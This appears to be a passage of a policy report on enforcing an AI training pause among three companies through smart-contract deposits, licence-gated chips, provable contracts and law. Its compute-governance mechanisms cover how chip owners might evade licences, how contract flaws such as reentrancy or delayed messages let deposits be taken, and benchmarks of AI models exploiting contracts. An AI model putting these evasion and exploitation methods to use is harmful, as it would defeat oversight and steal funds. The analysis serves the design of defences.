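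The custodians could keep the key from A until the pause ended. But A made the encrypted file from an ordinary one, which it can keep, and it has no way to prove that it has deleted every copy. Locking up an old model also wouldn't stop A from training a new one.

Escrow could work as a threat instead. If A cheated, the custodians would publish the key and anyone could use the model. A spare copy wouldn't protect A, because the damage comes from other people having the weights. But publication might give a dangerous model to criminals, and it would give B and C some of the progress that the pause was meant to delay, so A could reasonably doubt that the custodians would publish the key.

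Withholding the key would work better if the weights had never existed outside protected hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that handles everything going in and out. The second processor could encrypt a model's weights so that only named chips could decrypt them, and A would never have an unencrypted copy to keep.

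If the rules let some models leave unencrypted, A could train them further or combine them on other machines. Petrie and colleagues think this is somewhat unlikely to help A more than a tenfold increase in computing power would. The companies could therefore limit A to roughly what 10^27 operations can achieve by letting models leave unencrypted only if they were trained with fewer than about 10^26 operations.

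### Chips that need a fresh licence

Protected hardware could also control training directly. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a simple system in which an AI chip runs only with a valid digital licence. The licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. A, B and C could connect such a system to their contract as follows:

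1. Before the pause, each company installs new firmware, the software built into a chip. It contains the public keys of five signers whom all three companies accept.
2. Each week, the signers look up A's state in the contract. If it is ACTIVE, at least four of them sign a new licence for each of A's chips.
3. The chip checks that the licence carries its own number, that it has not used the licence before, and that the signatures match the keys in its firmware. It then adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
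4. The meter counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.
5. If the contract shows that A has forfeited its deposit, the signers issue no more licences, and A's chips stop within about a week.

A stop command would be faster, but A controls what reaches its chips and could block the message. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues call an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

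The companies would have to decide whether the signers keep issuing licences to A during the 30 days it is CHALLENGED. A guilty company can use those licences to continue its run, but an innocent one may lose a month's business without them.

The contract cannot sign the licences itself, because anyone could read a key stored on a public blockchain. Chandra and colleagues observe that whoever holds the signing key is the real authority in such a system. Dividing that authority among five signers makes abuse harder, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates a similar proposal as speculative. That proposal, which requires several parties to approve a training run before it can start, has no prototype, and nobody has settled what should happen when a signer fails to respond.

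Counting clock cycles is also a blunt method, because a chip without a licence can't serve customers or run safety tests, just as it can't train models. Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline of permitted uses that no authority can withdraw, such as using small clusters of chips or running approved models with safeguards. A more advanced flexHEG could block only the operations that would take a training run over the limit.

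With that version, A could make a binding commitment by locking its chips for 180 days under a rule against runs above 10^27 operations. A could use the chips to prove to B and C that the rule was in force, and could not lift it early. So that no company had to commit all its chips before the others did, the companies could take turns committing part of them. If A began with a tenth, it would restrict only that tenth before B and C had to follow.

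Unlike a deposit, a lock of this kind doesn't become weaker as the gain from cheating grows. A chip that blocks the run will do so even if going first is worth $1 trillion, as in the earlier example. But the lock has to cover enough chips. If A owned 500,000 of the chips in the earlier example, about 64,000 together could exceed the limit in 180 days, so A would have to lock at least 87 per cent of its chips.

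### What exists and how owners might tamper with it

Many chips already contain parts of such a system. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that security features on an iPhone's chip keep out unauthorized applications. Google uses similar features to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives the example of Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions.

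Petrie concluded from public documents that NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, probably had the essential security features for his design. He estimated in 2024 that chips already in use could support the design within a year. Better protection against physical attack would take longer, with CNAS estimating 18 months to four years of work by leading companies. Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the new chips would be in use, and in April 2026 he still classed on-chip meters and off-switches as needing research and development.

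A full flexHEG would mainly require new chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that older chips would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then add it to existing chips. Even on that estimate, a pause that began in early 2027 would end before the hardware was ready.

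An owner would have physical possession of the chips and could try to escape the licences. Petrie considers several ways to do this, including loading old firmware, reusing a licence, interfering with the meter and saving up licences for later. Common defences include firmware that the chip accepts only with the manufacturer's signature, a permanent record of used licences, and several meters that the chip compares with one another. The signers could also demand proof that a chip had used its last licence before they issued the next. Physical attacks would remain possible, but A might have to repeat a delicate procedure on tens of thousands of chips.

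*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets different standards for different purposes. For checking how a company has used its chips, it is enough that tampering with a large number of them would leave visible traces. For guaranteeing how it will use them, the enclosure should permanently disable a chip before an attacker can get around the rule. Visible traces might be enough for A, B and C, because they also have deposits. An inspector who found broken seals could report a breach if the contract defined tampering as one.

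An attacker who obtained the licence signers' keys or the manufacturer's firmware-signing key would not need to open a chip. Because the manufacturer approves the firmware, A, B and C can't build this system without the companies that make their chips. A developer that designed its own chips might hold the firmware key itself, but its rivals would want someone else to control it.

### Running only what comes with a proof

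*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes "provable contracts," in which secure hardware permits an action only after checking a mathematical proof that the action meets a formal rule. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro wrote the 2014 article that connected smart contracts with AI. They describe provable contracts as a generalization of smart contracts that could govern drones, AI chips or machines that make DNA.

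Suppose A's chips worked this way and the rule forbade any training program from using more than 10^27 operations. A would submit its program with a proof, which might show that the program repeats one step exactly 400,000 times and that each step uses at most 2 × 10^21 operations, so the total cannot exceed 8 × 10^26. The hardware would check the proof and run the program only if every line was correct. If A was continuing to train an existing model, the hardware would also need a reliable count of the operations already used to train that model.

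B and C would not have to trust A, or the AI system that wrote the proof, because they could check the proof themselves. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it requires a huge search, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker only 300 lines long. They expected AI to take over the search. AI agents have since written most of the game-theory proofs mentioned earlier, which suggests that this part of their plan is becoming practical. A second provable contract, which they call a meta-contract, could control changes to the rule, for instance by requiring all three companies to vote for any change.

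The main objection is that harm and safety are hard to state formally. Even if a program is proven to meet a rule, the rule may not match what its writers intended. Whether an action is harmful may also depend on facts outside the computer. Petrie and colleagues give the example of chips used to search a computer system for weaknesses. The chips can't determine whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

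Tegmark and Omohundro reply that many valuable rules are much easier to state than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as a rule that nobody can enter a computer system without valid credentials. For harder rules, they want people to write the specification with help from AI. In a later essay, *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro adds that fields such as engineering and economics already have precise foundations and textbooks, which language models can help translate into formal language. The formal version is typically four to ten times as long as the original.

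The reply is convincing for passwords and operation counts, but less so for safety in general. A translator must choose one exact meaning for each vague term, and A, B and C could disagree about that choice as they would about the wording of an ordinary contract. A proof also depends on assumptions about the hardware, and those assumptions can be wrong. Omohundro notes that certain patterns of memory access can change stored data in common memory chips. He suggests requiring a proof that a program avoids these patterns, but that protects only against known weaknesses.

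Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that most programs with safety proofs will not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify easily. They hope that AI will become able to convert what a network has learned into ordinary code. A, B and C train neural networks, so they could not soon prove much about how their models behave. They could more easily prove how much computation a training program uses, since that depends little on what the model learns. The larger obstacle to enforcing their limit of 10^27 operations is the secure hardware, which Tegmark and Omohundro list among the unsolved problems.

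## Protecting the contract from bugs, changes and attack

Chips that block a forbidden run may take years to arrive. Until then, the agreement among A, B and C depends on a program that holds $75 billion in deposits. Even if nobody bribes the reporters, someone could take that money or escape the penalty by exploiting a bug, gaining the power to change the code, delaying a message or forging a signature.

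### Code that pays the wrong party

The pseudocode for the pause contains a mistake that could cost two of the companies their entire deposits. Once the 180 days and the 60 extra days are over, the program carries out two lines for each company:

```
return the deposit
state = RELEASED
```

The program sends the money before it records the payment. Suppose the deposits are in ether and A's address belongs to another smart contract, which A wrote. When ether reaches a smart contract, that contract's code can run before the sender's program moves on to its next line. A's code requests the deposit again at that point. A's state is still ACTIVE, so the pause contract sends another $25 billion. A third request empties the contract. Swapping the two lines would prevent the theft, because A's state would already be RELEASED when the second request arrived.

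Programmers call this flaw reentrancy. In June 2016, a thief used it against The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and had raised about $150 million in ether. The thief withdrew the same money repeatedly, in payments that were all valid under the fund's code, and moved about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million to $60 million at the time.

The code also prevented the thief from spending the ether for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used that time to write software that would move the ether to a new contract, from which investors could reclaim their money. On 20 July, most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted the change. The change was a hard fork, meaning that computers running the old software would reject it. A minority kept the old software, and the theft was never reversed on their version of the ledger, Ethereum Classic.

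So a program can pay the wrong party while running exactly as written, and a large enough loss can lead people to rewrite a ledger that no single party can alter. The stolen ether was about 4 per cent of all ether in 2016. If ether cost $2,000, the three deposits would amount to 37.5 million ether, or nearly a third of the current supply. A theft on that scale would create great pressure for another fork. A might also campaign for a fork after losing its deposit fairly, though it would have to persuade thousands of strangers that the panel was wrong. If the deposits were in dollar-backed tokens, the issuer would decide the outcome, because it would choose which version of the ledger to honour.

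### Finding mistakes before a thief does

The usual defence is an audit, in which outside programmers read the code, try to attack it and report what they find. Formal verification goes further by using software to try to prove that the program has a specified property for every possible sequence of messages. For example, the property might be that the contract never sends a company more than that company paid in. An attempt to prove this for the pseudocode would fail at the two lines above.

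As with provable contracts, a proof covers only the properties someone specified. Suppose the oracle falsely reports A on day 70, and the panel signs a "rejected" ruling on day 80. On day 120, the oracle reports a real breach. A copies the old ruling from the public ledger and sends it again. If the code checks only the signature and the deadline, it accepts the ruling and A becomes ACTIVE. A never receives more than its own deposit, so the proof would not expose this flaw. The companies could fix it by numbering the reports and requiring each ruling to include its report's number.

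AI models can now find and exploit many such mistakes. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic tested ten models on 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Each model worked on a private copy of the blockchain. To succeed, it had to end up with more money than it started with. Together the models succeeded against 207 contracts and took $550 million in simulated money.

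Because some of those thefts might have appeared in the models' training data, the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves had robbed after March 2025. Three leading models exploited 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million. They then gave two models 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One flaw was in a function meant only to calculate a user's reward. The programmer had forgotten to mark it as read-only, so anyone could increase their own balance by calling it repeatedly. Running one of the models, GPT-5, on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or about $1.22 each.

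EVMbench, a test that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, uses about 120 serious flaws from 40 professional audits. It measures whether models can find the flaws, repair them without breaking the contract, and exploit them on a test blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in about 72 per cent of the exploitation tasks, compared with about 32 per cent for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. An auditor has to find every flaw because a thief needs only one. When the models had to list all the flaws in a body of code, even the best found less than half, partly because some stopped after finding one.

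The best models can probably do more now than these results show. The results also come mostly from contracts with known flaws, so they don't measure how likely a carefully checked program is to contain one. The pause contract is easier to check because its logic fits on a page. Each company could have its best model attack the code for a month before anyone paid in, and the companies could offer a reward for each flaw found. But a company that found a way to take $50 billion from the other two might stay silent unless the reward was enormous.

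### Who can change the code

An administrator key is a cryptographic key, often split among several holders, that can pause or change a smart contract. It would let the companies repair a flaw later, but whoever controls the key could also replace the rule that returns deposits with one that sends them to a thief. A contract without a key is safe from this danger, but nobody can repair it.

Both dangers have led to large losses. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed shared code that hundreds of digital wallets made by the company Parity relied on. This froze about 514,000 ether, then worth more than $150 million. The owners asked for a fork like the one that rescued The DAO's investors, but Ethereum's users did not agree to one.

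In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, by tricking it into changing a smart contract's code. The contract held some of Bybit's ether and required signatures from several people. The thieves broke into the computer of a developer at the company that supplied the signing software, then altered what Bybit's signers saw on their screens. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer, but the code change they approved gave the thieves control of the contract.

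As with the power to amend the limit, each way of assigning this power has a drawback.

| Who can change the code | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Nobody | A flaw remains until the contract ends |
| Any two of the three companies | A and B could award themselves C's deposit |
| All three companies together | A company that benefits from a flaw could veto the repair |
| Five of seven outsiders | A thief or a government could deceive or coerce five people |

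Outsiders seem the best choice if the companies limit the outsiders' powers. Any three of the seven might be allowed to pause the contract for up to 21 days, while a change would need five signatures and take effect only after 14 days. At Bybit, such a delay could have given someone time to notice that the signers had approved the wrong thing. A thief could study a proposed repair to find the flaw it was meant to fix, so the contract should stay paused until the repair takes effect.

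The countdown to each deadline should also stop during a pause. Otherwise A could persuade three of the outsiders to pause the contract for the last 21 of the panel's 30 days. The panel's ruling would then arrive too late, and A would keep its deposit.

### Messages that arrive too late

A could try to do the same without the outsiders' help by delaying the panel's message before it reaches the ledger. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. Most messages first wait in a public queue, and whoever assembles the next block chooses which to include and in what order. Traders pay for a favourable place in that order. For example, a trader who sees a large purchase waiting can buy first, let the purchase raise the price, and then sell.

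Delay is a greater danger to the pause than reordering. Suppose the oracle reports A an hour before the contract's final deadline. If A can keep the report off the ledger for that hour, it can withdraw $25 billion. A player used a similar tactic in 2018 to win about $3 million in Fomo3D, an Ethereum game whose prize went to the last person to buy a token before a clock ran out. After buying, the player filled the next few blocks with high-fee messages, which kept other buyers out.

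Ethereum has since made this tactic harder. The minimum fee now rises by up to an eighth after each full block, so it doubles in just over a minute if every block is full. A could instead pay the firms that assemble blocks to leave out the report. But even if the firms that assemble 99 per cent of blocks agreed, the report would wait only about 20 minutes on average, and there would be about a 5 per cent chance of keeping it out for an hour. To exclude it for days, A would need a large share of Ethereum's computers to reject every block that contained it.

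The simplest protection is to avoid making $25 billion depend on what happens in the last hour before a deadline. The contract could require a company to announce its withdrawal and then wait a week, during which a report would still count. The oracle and the panel could also aim to send their messages several days before each deadline.

The Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) describes a more general remedy planned for Hegotá, the network's upgrade after next. Several of the people who check blocks would each list messages that the next block had to contain, and the others would reject a block that left them out. The foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, also wants to hide the contents of messages until they are in a block, which would make it harder for A to pick out the report against it.

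### The signatures under the contract

All these protections depend on nobody being able to forge the signature of the oracle, the panel or an administrator. An Ethereum account has a private key, which is a very large secret number, and a public key calculated from it using an elliptic curve. This calculation is easy to do but, as far as anyone has publicly shown, impractical to reverse on today's computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could reverse it, revealing the private key needed to forge signatures.

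The pause contract has no private key, so nobody could steal the deposits by working one out. A would have to forge somebody's message, such as a false "rejected" from the panel in response to a true report. If B had withdrawn its deposit to an ordinary account, A could forge B's signature and take the money from there.

AI has made such a discovery easier to imagine. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

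An unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had used before. Researchers already knew that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but not whether anyone could find one efficiently. The symmetry cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores.

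HAWK-256 is a small version meant as a challenge for researchers, and larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack. But the finding meant HAWK needed keys twice as long for the same security, which removed much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it from the competition, according to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026), a blog post for the security company Entrust. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, and the attack does not apply to the signatures that Bitcoin and Ethereum use.

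The process is more directly relevant to A, B and C. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the person guiding the model was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Mythos also made an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method, 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack is still completely impractical. The model found the faster attack in about a week, but two researchers needed almost a month to become confident that it was right.

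### Confirmed, reported and rumoured in December 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published four more papers on cryptography. They included a new way for quantum computers to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two lattice-based standards intended to replace today's encryption and signatures. The attack is only theoretical. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer who reviewed the work, says the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. But Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in the two standards.

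A more alarming claim had spread online over the preceding weekend. According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, social media users said an American AI company had broken RSA-2048, which protects much of online banking, and Elon Musk said he had heard this from a few people. The claim remains a rumour. No AI company said it had done this, and Anthropic's papers did not show it.

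On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed that there had been other discoveries, saying that leading AI companies had disclosed findings that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. It urged the operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency also advised isolating and monitoring systems that could not be fixed immediately.

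A joint statement by the NSA and two other US agencies said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. It also said that the agencies expect criminals and hostile states to gain similar AI capabilities. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the statement does not name the affected systems.

Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed the government's advice. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which also signed: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He said he could not yet give all the details. The next day, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advised organizations to keep to the NCSC's existing timetable and finish the most urgent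 changes by the start of 2031. He recommended a measured approach for most users.

It is still unclear what the companies found. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* carries a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed US official, the only source for this part of the story, says the warning concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's papers. The official would not say which companies made it.

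No public evidence shows that anyone can forge Bitcoin's or Ethereum's signatures. The agencies did not identify the affected systems, so their statements don't rule it out. Thieves have so far relied mostly on other weaknesses, such as stolen keys. For a pause starting in early 2027, another attack like the one on Bybit is therefore a more immediate concern than a mathematical breakthrough.

### Moving Ethereum to new signatures

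Ethereum's developers are preparing for a breakthrough in quantum computing anyway. The Ethereum Foundation's September plan aims to make the whole network resistant to quantum computers by December 2029. In November, the foundation called AI a "more urgent risk" than quantum computing and said it had doubled its protocol security team, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation doubles protocol security team* (2026).

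To meet that date, developers would have to deliver five major upgrades after the one due in December 2026, averaging one every 7.2 months. The foundation calls this schedule quite aggressive. As a fallback, it plans a smaller set of changes that would keep Ethereum running with weaker guarantees.

Some people want to move faster. The Block reports that Justin Drake, a foundation researcher, has proposed December 2028, and that Ethlabs, a nonprofit founded by former foundation researchers, wants 2027. The Block also reports that the foundation is keeping its 2029 deadline until it reviews the timetable in January, but another Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished, gives the foundation's target as mid-2028. The same article says that the communities behind some other currencies, notably Bitcoin, have less detailed plans.

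Ethereum intends to use signatures based on hashes, the same kind of fingerprint used in the training logs. Anthropic's November papers concern lattices, so they don't directly weaken this plan. But the new signatures take up more space. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum Foundation Isn’t Waiting for Quantum Computers to Become a Threat* gives 2,420 bytes for a signature under one version of ML-DSA, compared with 64 bytes for today's elliptic-curve signatures. It also reports that capacity fell by about 90 per cent on a test version of Solana, another blockchain, after developers introduced post-quantum signatures.

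A, B and C would not have to wait for the whole network, because their contract needs only a few signed messages and could check a hash-based signature itself. In the simplest version, each panel member does the following:

1. Before any accusation, the member picks two long random numbers for each report that might come. One number means "confirmed" and the other means "rejected".
2. The member stores the hashes of both numbers in the contract and keeps the numbers secret.
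3. To rule on a report, the member reveals the matching number.
4. The program calculates its hash and compares it with the stored one.

To forge a ruling, A would have to find a number that produces a known hash, which is a different problem from reversing a calculation on an elliptic curve. Using a new pair of numbers for each report would also stop A from reusing an old ruling. The companies could require an ordinary signature as well, so a forger would have to defeat both.

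This protects the rulings but not the ledger that records them. Ethereum's computers vote on new blocks with elliptic-curve signatures, and the foundation says only a hard fork can change that part of the system. A 240-day contract starting in January 2027 would end in September, before most of the proposed dates for the upgrade.

### When a party to the contract can break it first

A, B and C may be better able to break a smart contract's cryptography than the buyers and sellers who normally use one, because they build the models that are finding new attacks. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June and published it on 28 July, and the discoveries behind the December warning were still secret when the government announced them. Before a flaw is published, a frontier developer may know that the contract's cryptography is weak while the other parties still trust it. The same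 could happen with a flaw in the contract's code, since a developer can search for one with a model that no outside auditor has used.

Such knowledge would make the deposit a weaker deterrent. Suppose A found a secret way to escape half its penalties. Its q would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and the deposit needed to deter it would rise from $20.8 billion to $43.5 billion. But B and C would still think $25 billion was enough.

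A would still find it hard to use such a discovery secretly. If A forged a ruling, the panel would immediately know that it had not signed the ruling. A week's delay before a ruling took effect would give the panel time to object and the outsiders time to pause the contract. The issuer of a dollar-backed token could also freeze the money, a power that could disrupt an honest payout but would help here. A might gain little from stealing ether, because its price would probably collapse once people realized that somebody could forge signatures.

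These defences work only if the attacker can't forge the objection or the pause order too. The panel and the outsiders would need keys based on different mathematics from the rest of the contract, or a way to reach the token issuer by telephone. The companies could also promise to report any relevant discovery to an independent group of cryptographers within a few days. An evaluator embedded in a company might notice if the company broke that promise, but only with access to its security research as well as its training runs.

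## Making the contract hold up in court

If A forged a ruling or used a bug to take the other deposits, B and C would probably sue. A might sue if the program took its money after a false report. A judge would first have to decide whether the three companies had made a legally binding agreement, because a smart contract is a program and not necessarily a legal contract.

### When a program is also a contract

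A contract under English law requires an offer, an acceptance, something of value from each side, reasonably certain terms and an intention to be legally bound. A, B and C could provide all of these without signing a document. Publishing the program could count as the offer and paying in a deposit as the acceptance, and each company's restraint is something of value to the others. In 2021 the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, concluded that existing contract law could accommodate such agreements without a new statute. *Law Commission’s Work on Smart Legal Contracts* (Arya, 2021) describes three forms these agreements can take, which the table applies to the pause.

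| Form | How the pause would look | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Written agreement that code carries out | A document contains the promises, and the program only holds and pays the deposits | The program does something the document does not say |
| Hybrid | The document contains the limit on training, and the code sets the dates and amounts | The text and the code conflict |
| Code only | The program is the whole agreement | A judge has to work out from code what the companies promised |

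US contract law is mainly state law. Arizona, Illinois and Tennessee have defined "smart contract" by statute and provide that a contract does not lose legal effect solely because it is a smart contract, according to *UK Smart Contracts* (2022), a blog post that reproduces the first chapter of the Law Commission's advice. Even under these statutes, the companies must have agreed to something.

The code-only version of the pause may fail that requirement on the most important point, because nothing in the pseudocode forbids A from training a large model. The code only sends A's deposit to the fund if the oracle reports such a run and the panel confirms it. A could argue that it had only accepted a price for going ahead, which would leave B and C with no broken promise to sue over.

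A written agreement could say that no party may start a run above 10^27 operations. B and C could then ask for an injunction, a court order telling A to stop. English courts usually hold a party to an express promise not to do something, while a US court would also look for harm that money could not repair. Anyone who disobeys an injunction risks a fine or prison. Unlike the deposit, that threat keeps much of its deterrent effect when the gain from cheating reaches $1 trillion. B and C would still need evidence of the run.

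The agreement should also identify the program by its blockchain address and state whether the text or the code prevails if they conflict. The DAO, the investment fund robbed in 2016, gave its code priority over any explanation in English. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the thief relied on those terms to argue that the ether was now theirs.

If the companies don't name a governing law, a judge has to work out which country's law applies to a program that runs on thousands of computers. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law* reports that English courts might consider the location of a private key, but the keys for the pause could be in a dozen countries.

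The companies would probably prefer an arbitrator to a court, because hearings can be private and more than 170 countries have signed a convention on enforcing arbitrators' decisions. They could appoint the contract's appeals panel as the arbitrators. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, published suitable rules in 2021. Under these rules, arbitrators aim to decide within 30 days and can use a cryptographic key to move the disputed assets themselves. Most companies would still want a written document alongside the code. The law firm Slaughter and May notes the Law Commission's view that commercial contracts are usually too complex and nuanced for code alone.

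### What a judge would take the code to mean

A court may still have to interpret the program. The Law Commission's *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021) proposes a "reasonable coder" test, in which the court asks what a reasonable person who knew the programming language would think the code instructed the computer to do. If the court instead took the code to mean whatever the computer does when running it, the program could never depart from its own terms.

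In the Commission's example, a program is meant to send 10 ether from Bob to Alice every week, but an unforeseen upgrade to the programming language makes it send only five in week three. If the code's meaning is whatever it does when it runs, Bob owed five. The reasonable coder test lets Alice argue that he owed 10, and an expert would tell the court which reading the code supports.

The same test would help B and C if A used the reentrancy flaw to collect all three deposits. A coder who read "return the deposit" followed by "state = RELEASED" would probably conclude that each company should receive its own deposit once. A could not keep the other $50 billion just because the program sent it.

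The test works only for code that people can read. A blockchain stores a version of the code translated for machines, and the Commission accepts that if the terms are in that version, running it may be the only way to find out what they mean. A, B and C should therefore attach the original source code to their agreement and state that this code contains the terms.

### Whether the forfeiture is a penalty

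Even if everyone agrees on what the code means, a court may refuse to enforce a clause that punishes a breach too heavily. In the leading English case, Cavendish v Makdessi (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a clause is a penalty if it imposes a burden out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept.

Talal El Makdessi sold control of an advertising business and promised not to compete with it. When he broke the promise, a clause in the contract ended his right to tens of millions of dollars in later payments, and the court upheld the clause. In a case decided at the same time, the court also upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing from the overstay, but it had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces for other drivers.

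A forfeiture of $20.8 billion, the smallest deposit that deterred cheating in the earlier example, has a good chance of passing this test. B and C have an interest in preventing a dangerous race, beyond compensation for lost business. The court also said that when well-advised parties with similar bargaining power negotiate a clause, judges should start from a strong presumption that the parties know best what is legitimate.

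US courts generally apply a stricter rule. Parties may fix damages in advance, but the amount must be reasonable given the expected or actual loss and how hard that loss is to prove. In the earlier payoff table, B loses $20 billion if it waits while A goes ahead. The deposit is close to that figure, and the loss from falling behind in AI would be hard to prove.

That match is a coincidence, however, because the formula for the deposit does not include B's loss. If q, a cheat's chance of losing its deposit, were 0.1, the deposit would have to be $125 billion, about six times B's loss, and a US judge would probably call it a penalty. The companies should at least record their estimates of what a breach would cost the others.

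The fund creates another difficulty in the United States, where agreed damages are meant to compensate the injured party. Most of A's money would go to the fund rather than to B and C, so the payment would look more like a fine.

English courts apply the penalty rule only to the consequences of a breach, so the companies could try to avoid the rule by calling the $20.8 billion a fee for permission to start a large run. A judge would look past the label if the clause was really a penalty. If the judge accepted that it was a fee, A would have a right to start the run by paying $20.8 billion, and B and C would lose the injunction.

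Automatic payment changes who has to sue, but the test stays the same. Under an ordinary contract, B and C would have to pursue A for the money. Here the fund already has it, so A must persuade a court to order its return. Courts sometimes order this. In 1993 the Privy Council, Jamaica's highest court of appeal, made a bank return a 25 per cent deposit on a land sale, less any loss the bank had suffered, because the deposit was unreasonably large.

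The risk of such an order weakens deterrence. If courts gave back one forfeited deposit in five to companies that really had cheated, q would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. The deposit needed to deter A would rise to $26.3 billion, more than the $25 billion in the specification. A larger deposit would deter A again, but it would also be easier to challenge in court as a penalty.

### After the program has paid

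Suppose the panel confirms a breach on day 90 because of a forged log, and someone discovers the forgery on day 150. A court can't erase the payment from the ledger. The Law Commission's solution, as Norton Rose Fulbright describes it, is to order an "equal and opposite" second transaction. The fund would send $25 billion back to A, if it had not spent the money. But the pause ended for B and C on day 90, and a second transaction couldn't undo the runs they had started since.

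Returning the same assets may not be fair, either. In the Singapore case Quoine v B2C2, a fault in 2017 cut off price data on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. The trading firm B2C2 had given its software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market price. The exchange's software automatically bought ether at that price for two customers, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won. But the trial judge refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that the order would have been too harsh, so B2C2 had to seek damages instead.

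Quoine argued that B2C2 could not rely on such an obvious mistake. In 2020 the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, because the software did what he had written. He had not been trying to exploit anyone's error.

This reasoning doesn't fit AI agents well. B's agent might write a withdrawal program that also takes A's deposit through a flaw, without any person at B knowing. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the Law Commission wants courts to clarify whose knowledge counts and when. The three companies could avoid the question by agreeing that any company that receives more than its own deposit must return the excess, regardless of who knew what.

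Bankruptcy would bring in creditors who never joined the contract. If A filed for bankruptcy in the United States on day 100, an automatic stay would halt most attempts to take its property, including its right to get the deposit back. The program would not detect the filing, and if it paid the fund on day 130, A's creditors could ask the court to reverse the transfer. The fund would be in a stronger position if it had received a security interest, which is a legal claim on the deposit, before the pause began. A clause that took the deposit merely because A had gone bankrupt would probably fail in US and English courts.

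A might also ask a court for an injunction to stop the payment. The court could order the panel not to sign a ruling until the court had heard the case, which might take months. But if the panel doesn't rule within 30 days, the program treats the oracle's report as rejected. The oracle could report the same run again, but if the case outlasted the contract, A could withdraw its money without having proved anything.

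The outsiders who hold the administrator keys could stop the countdown for 21 days, but the case may last longer than that. The program should accept a signed order from the arbitrator that freezes both the deposit and the deadlines until the case is over. The same kind of order could halt the contract if a court found the whole pause illegal, for instance under competition law.

### Whom a court can order to act

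A court can give orders to people and companies, but not to a program. The US case of Van Loon v Department of the Treasury dealt with code that nobody controlled. The code was Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that conceal where cryptocurrency came from. The Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. By then its developers had permanently given up the power to change the main contracts.

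In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that these contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury therefore could not block them under a law that covers the property of foreign persons. The decision interprets one sanctions law and binds only some US courts, but the practical difficulty of blocking such contracts is general. People could still use these contracts while the sanctions were in force.

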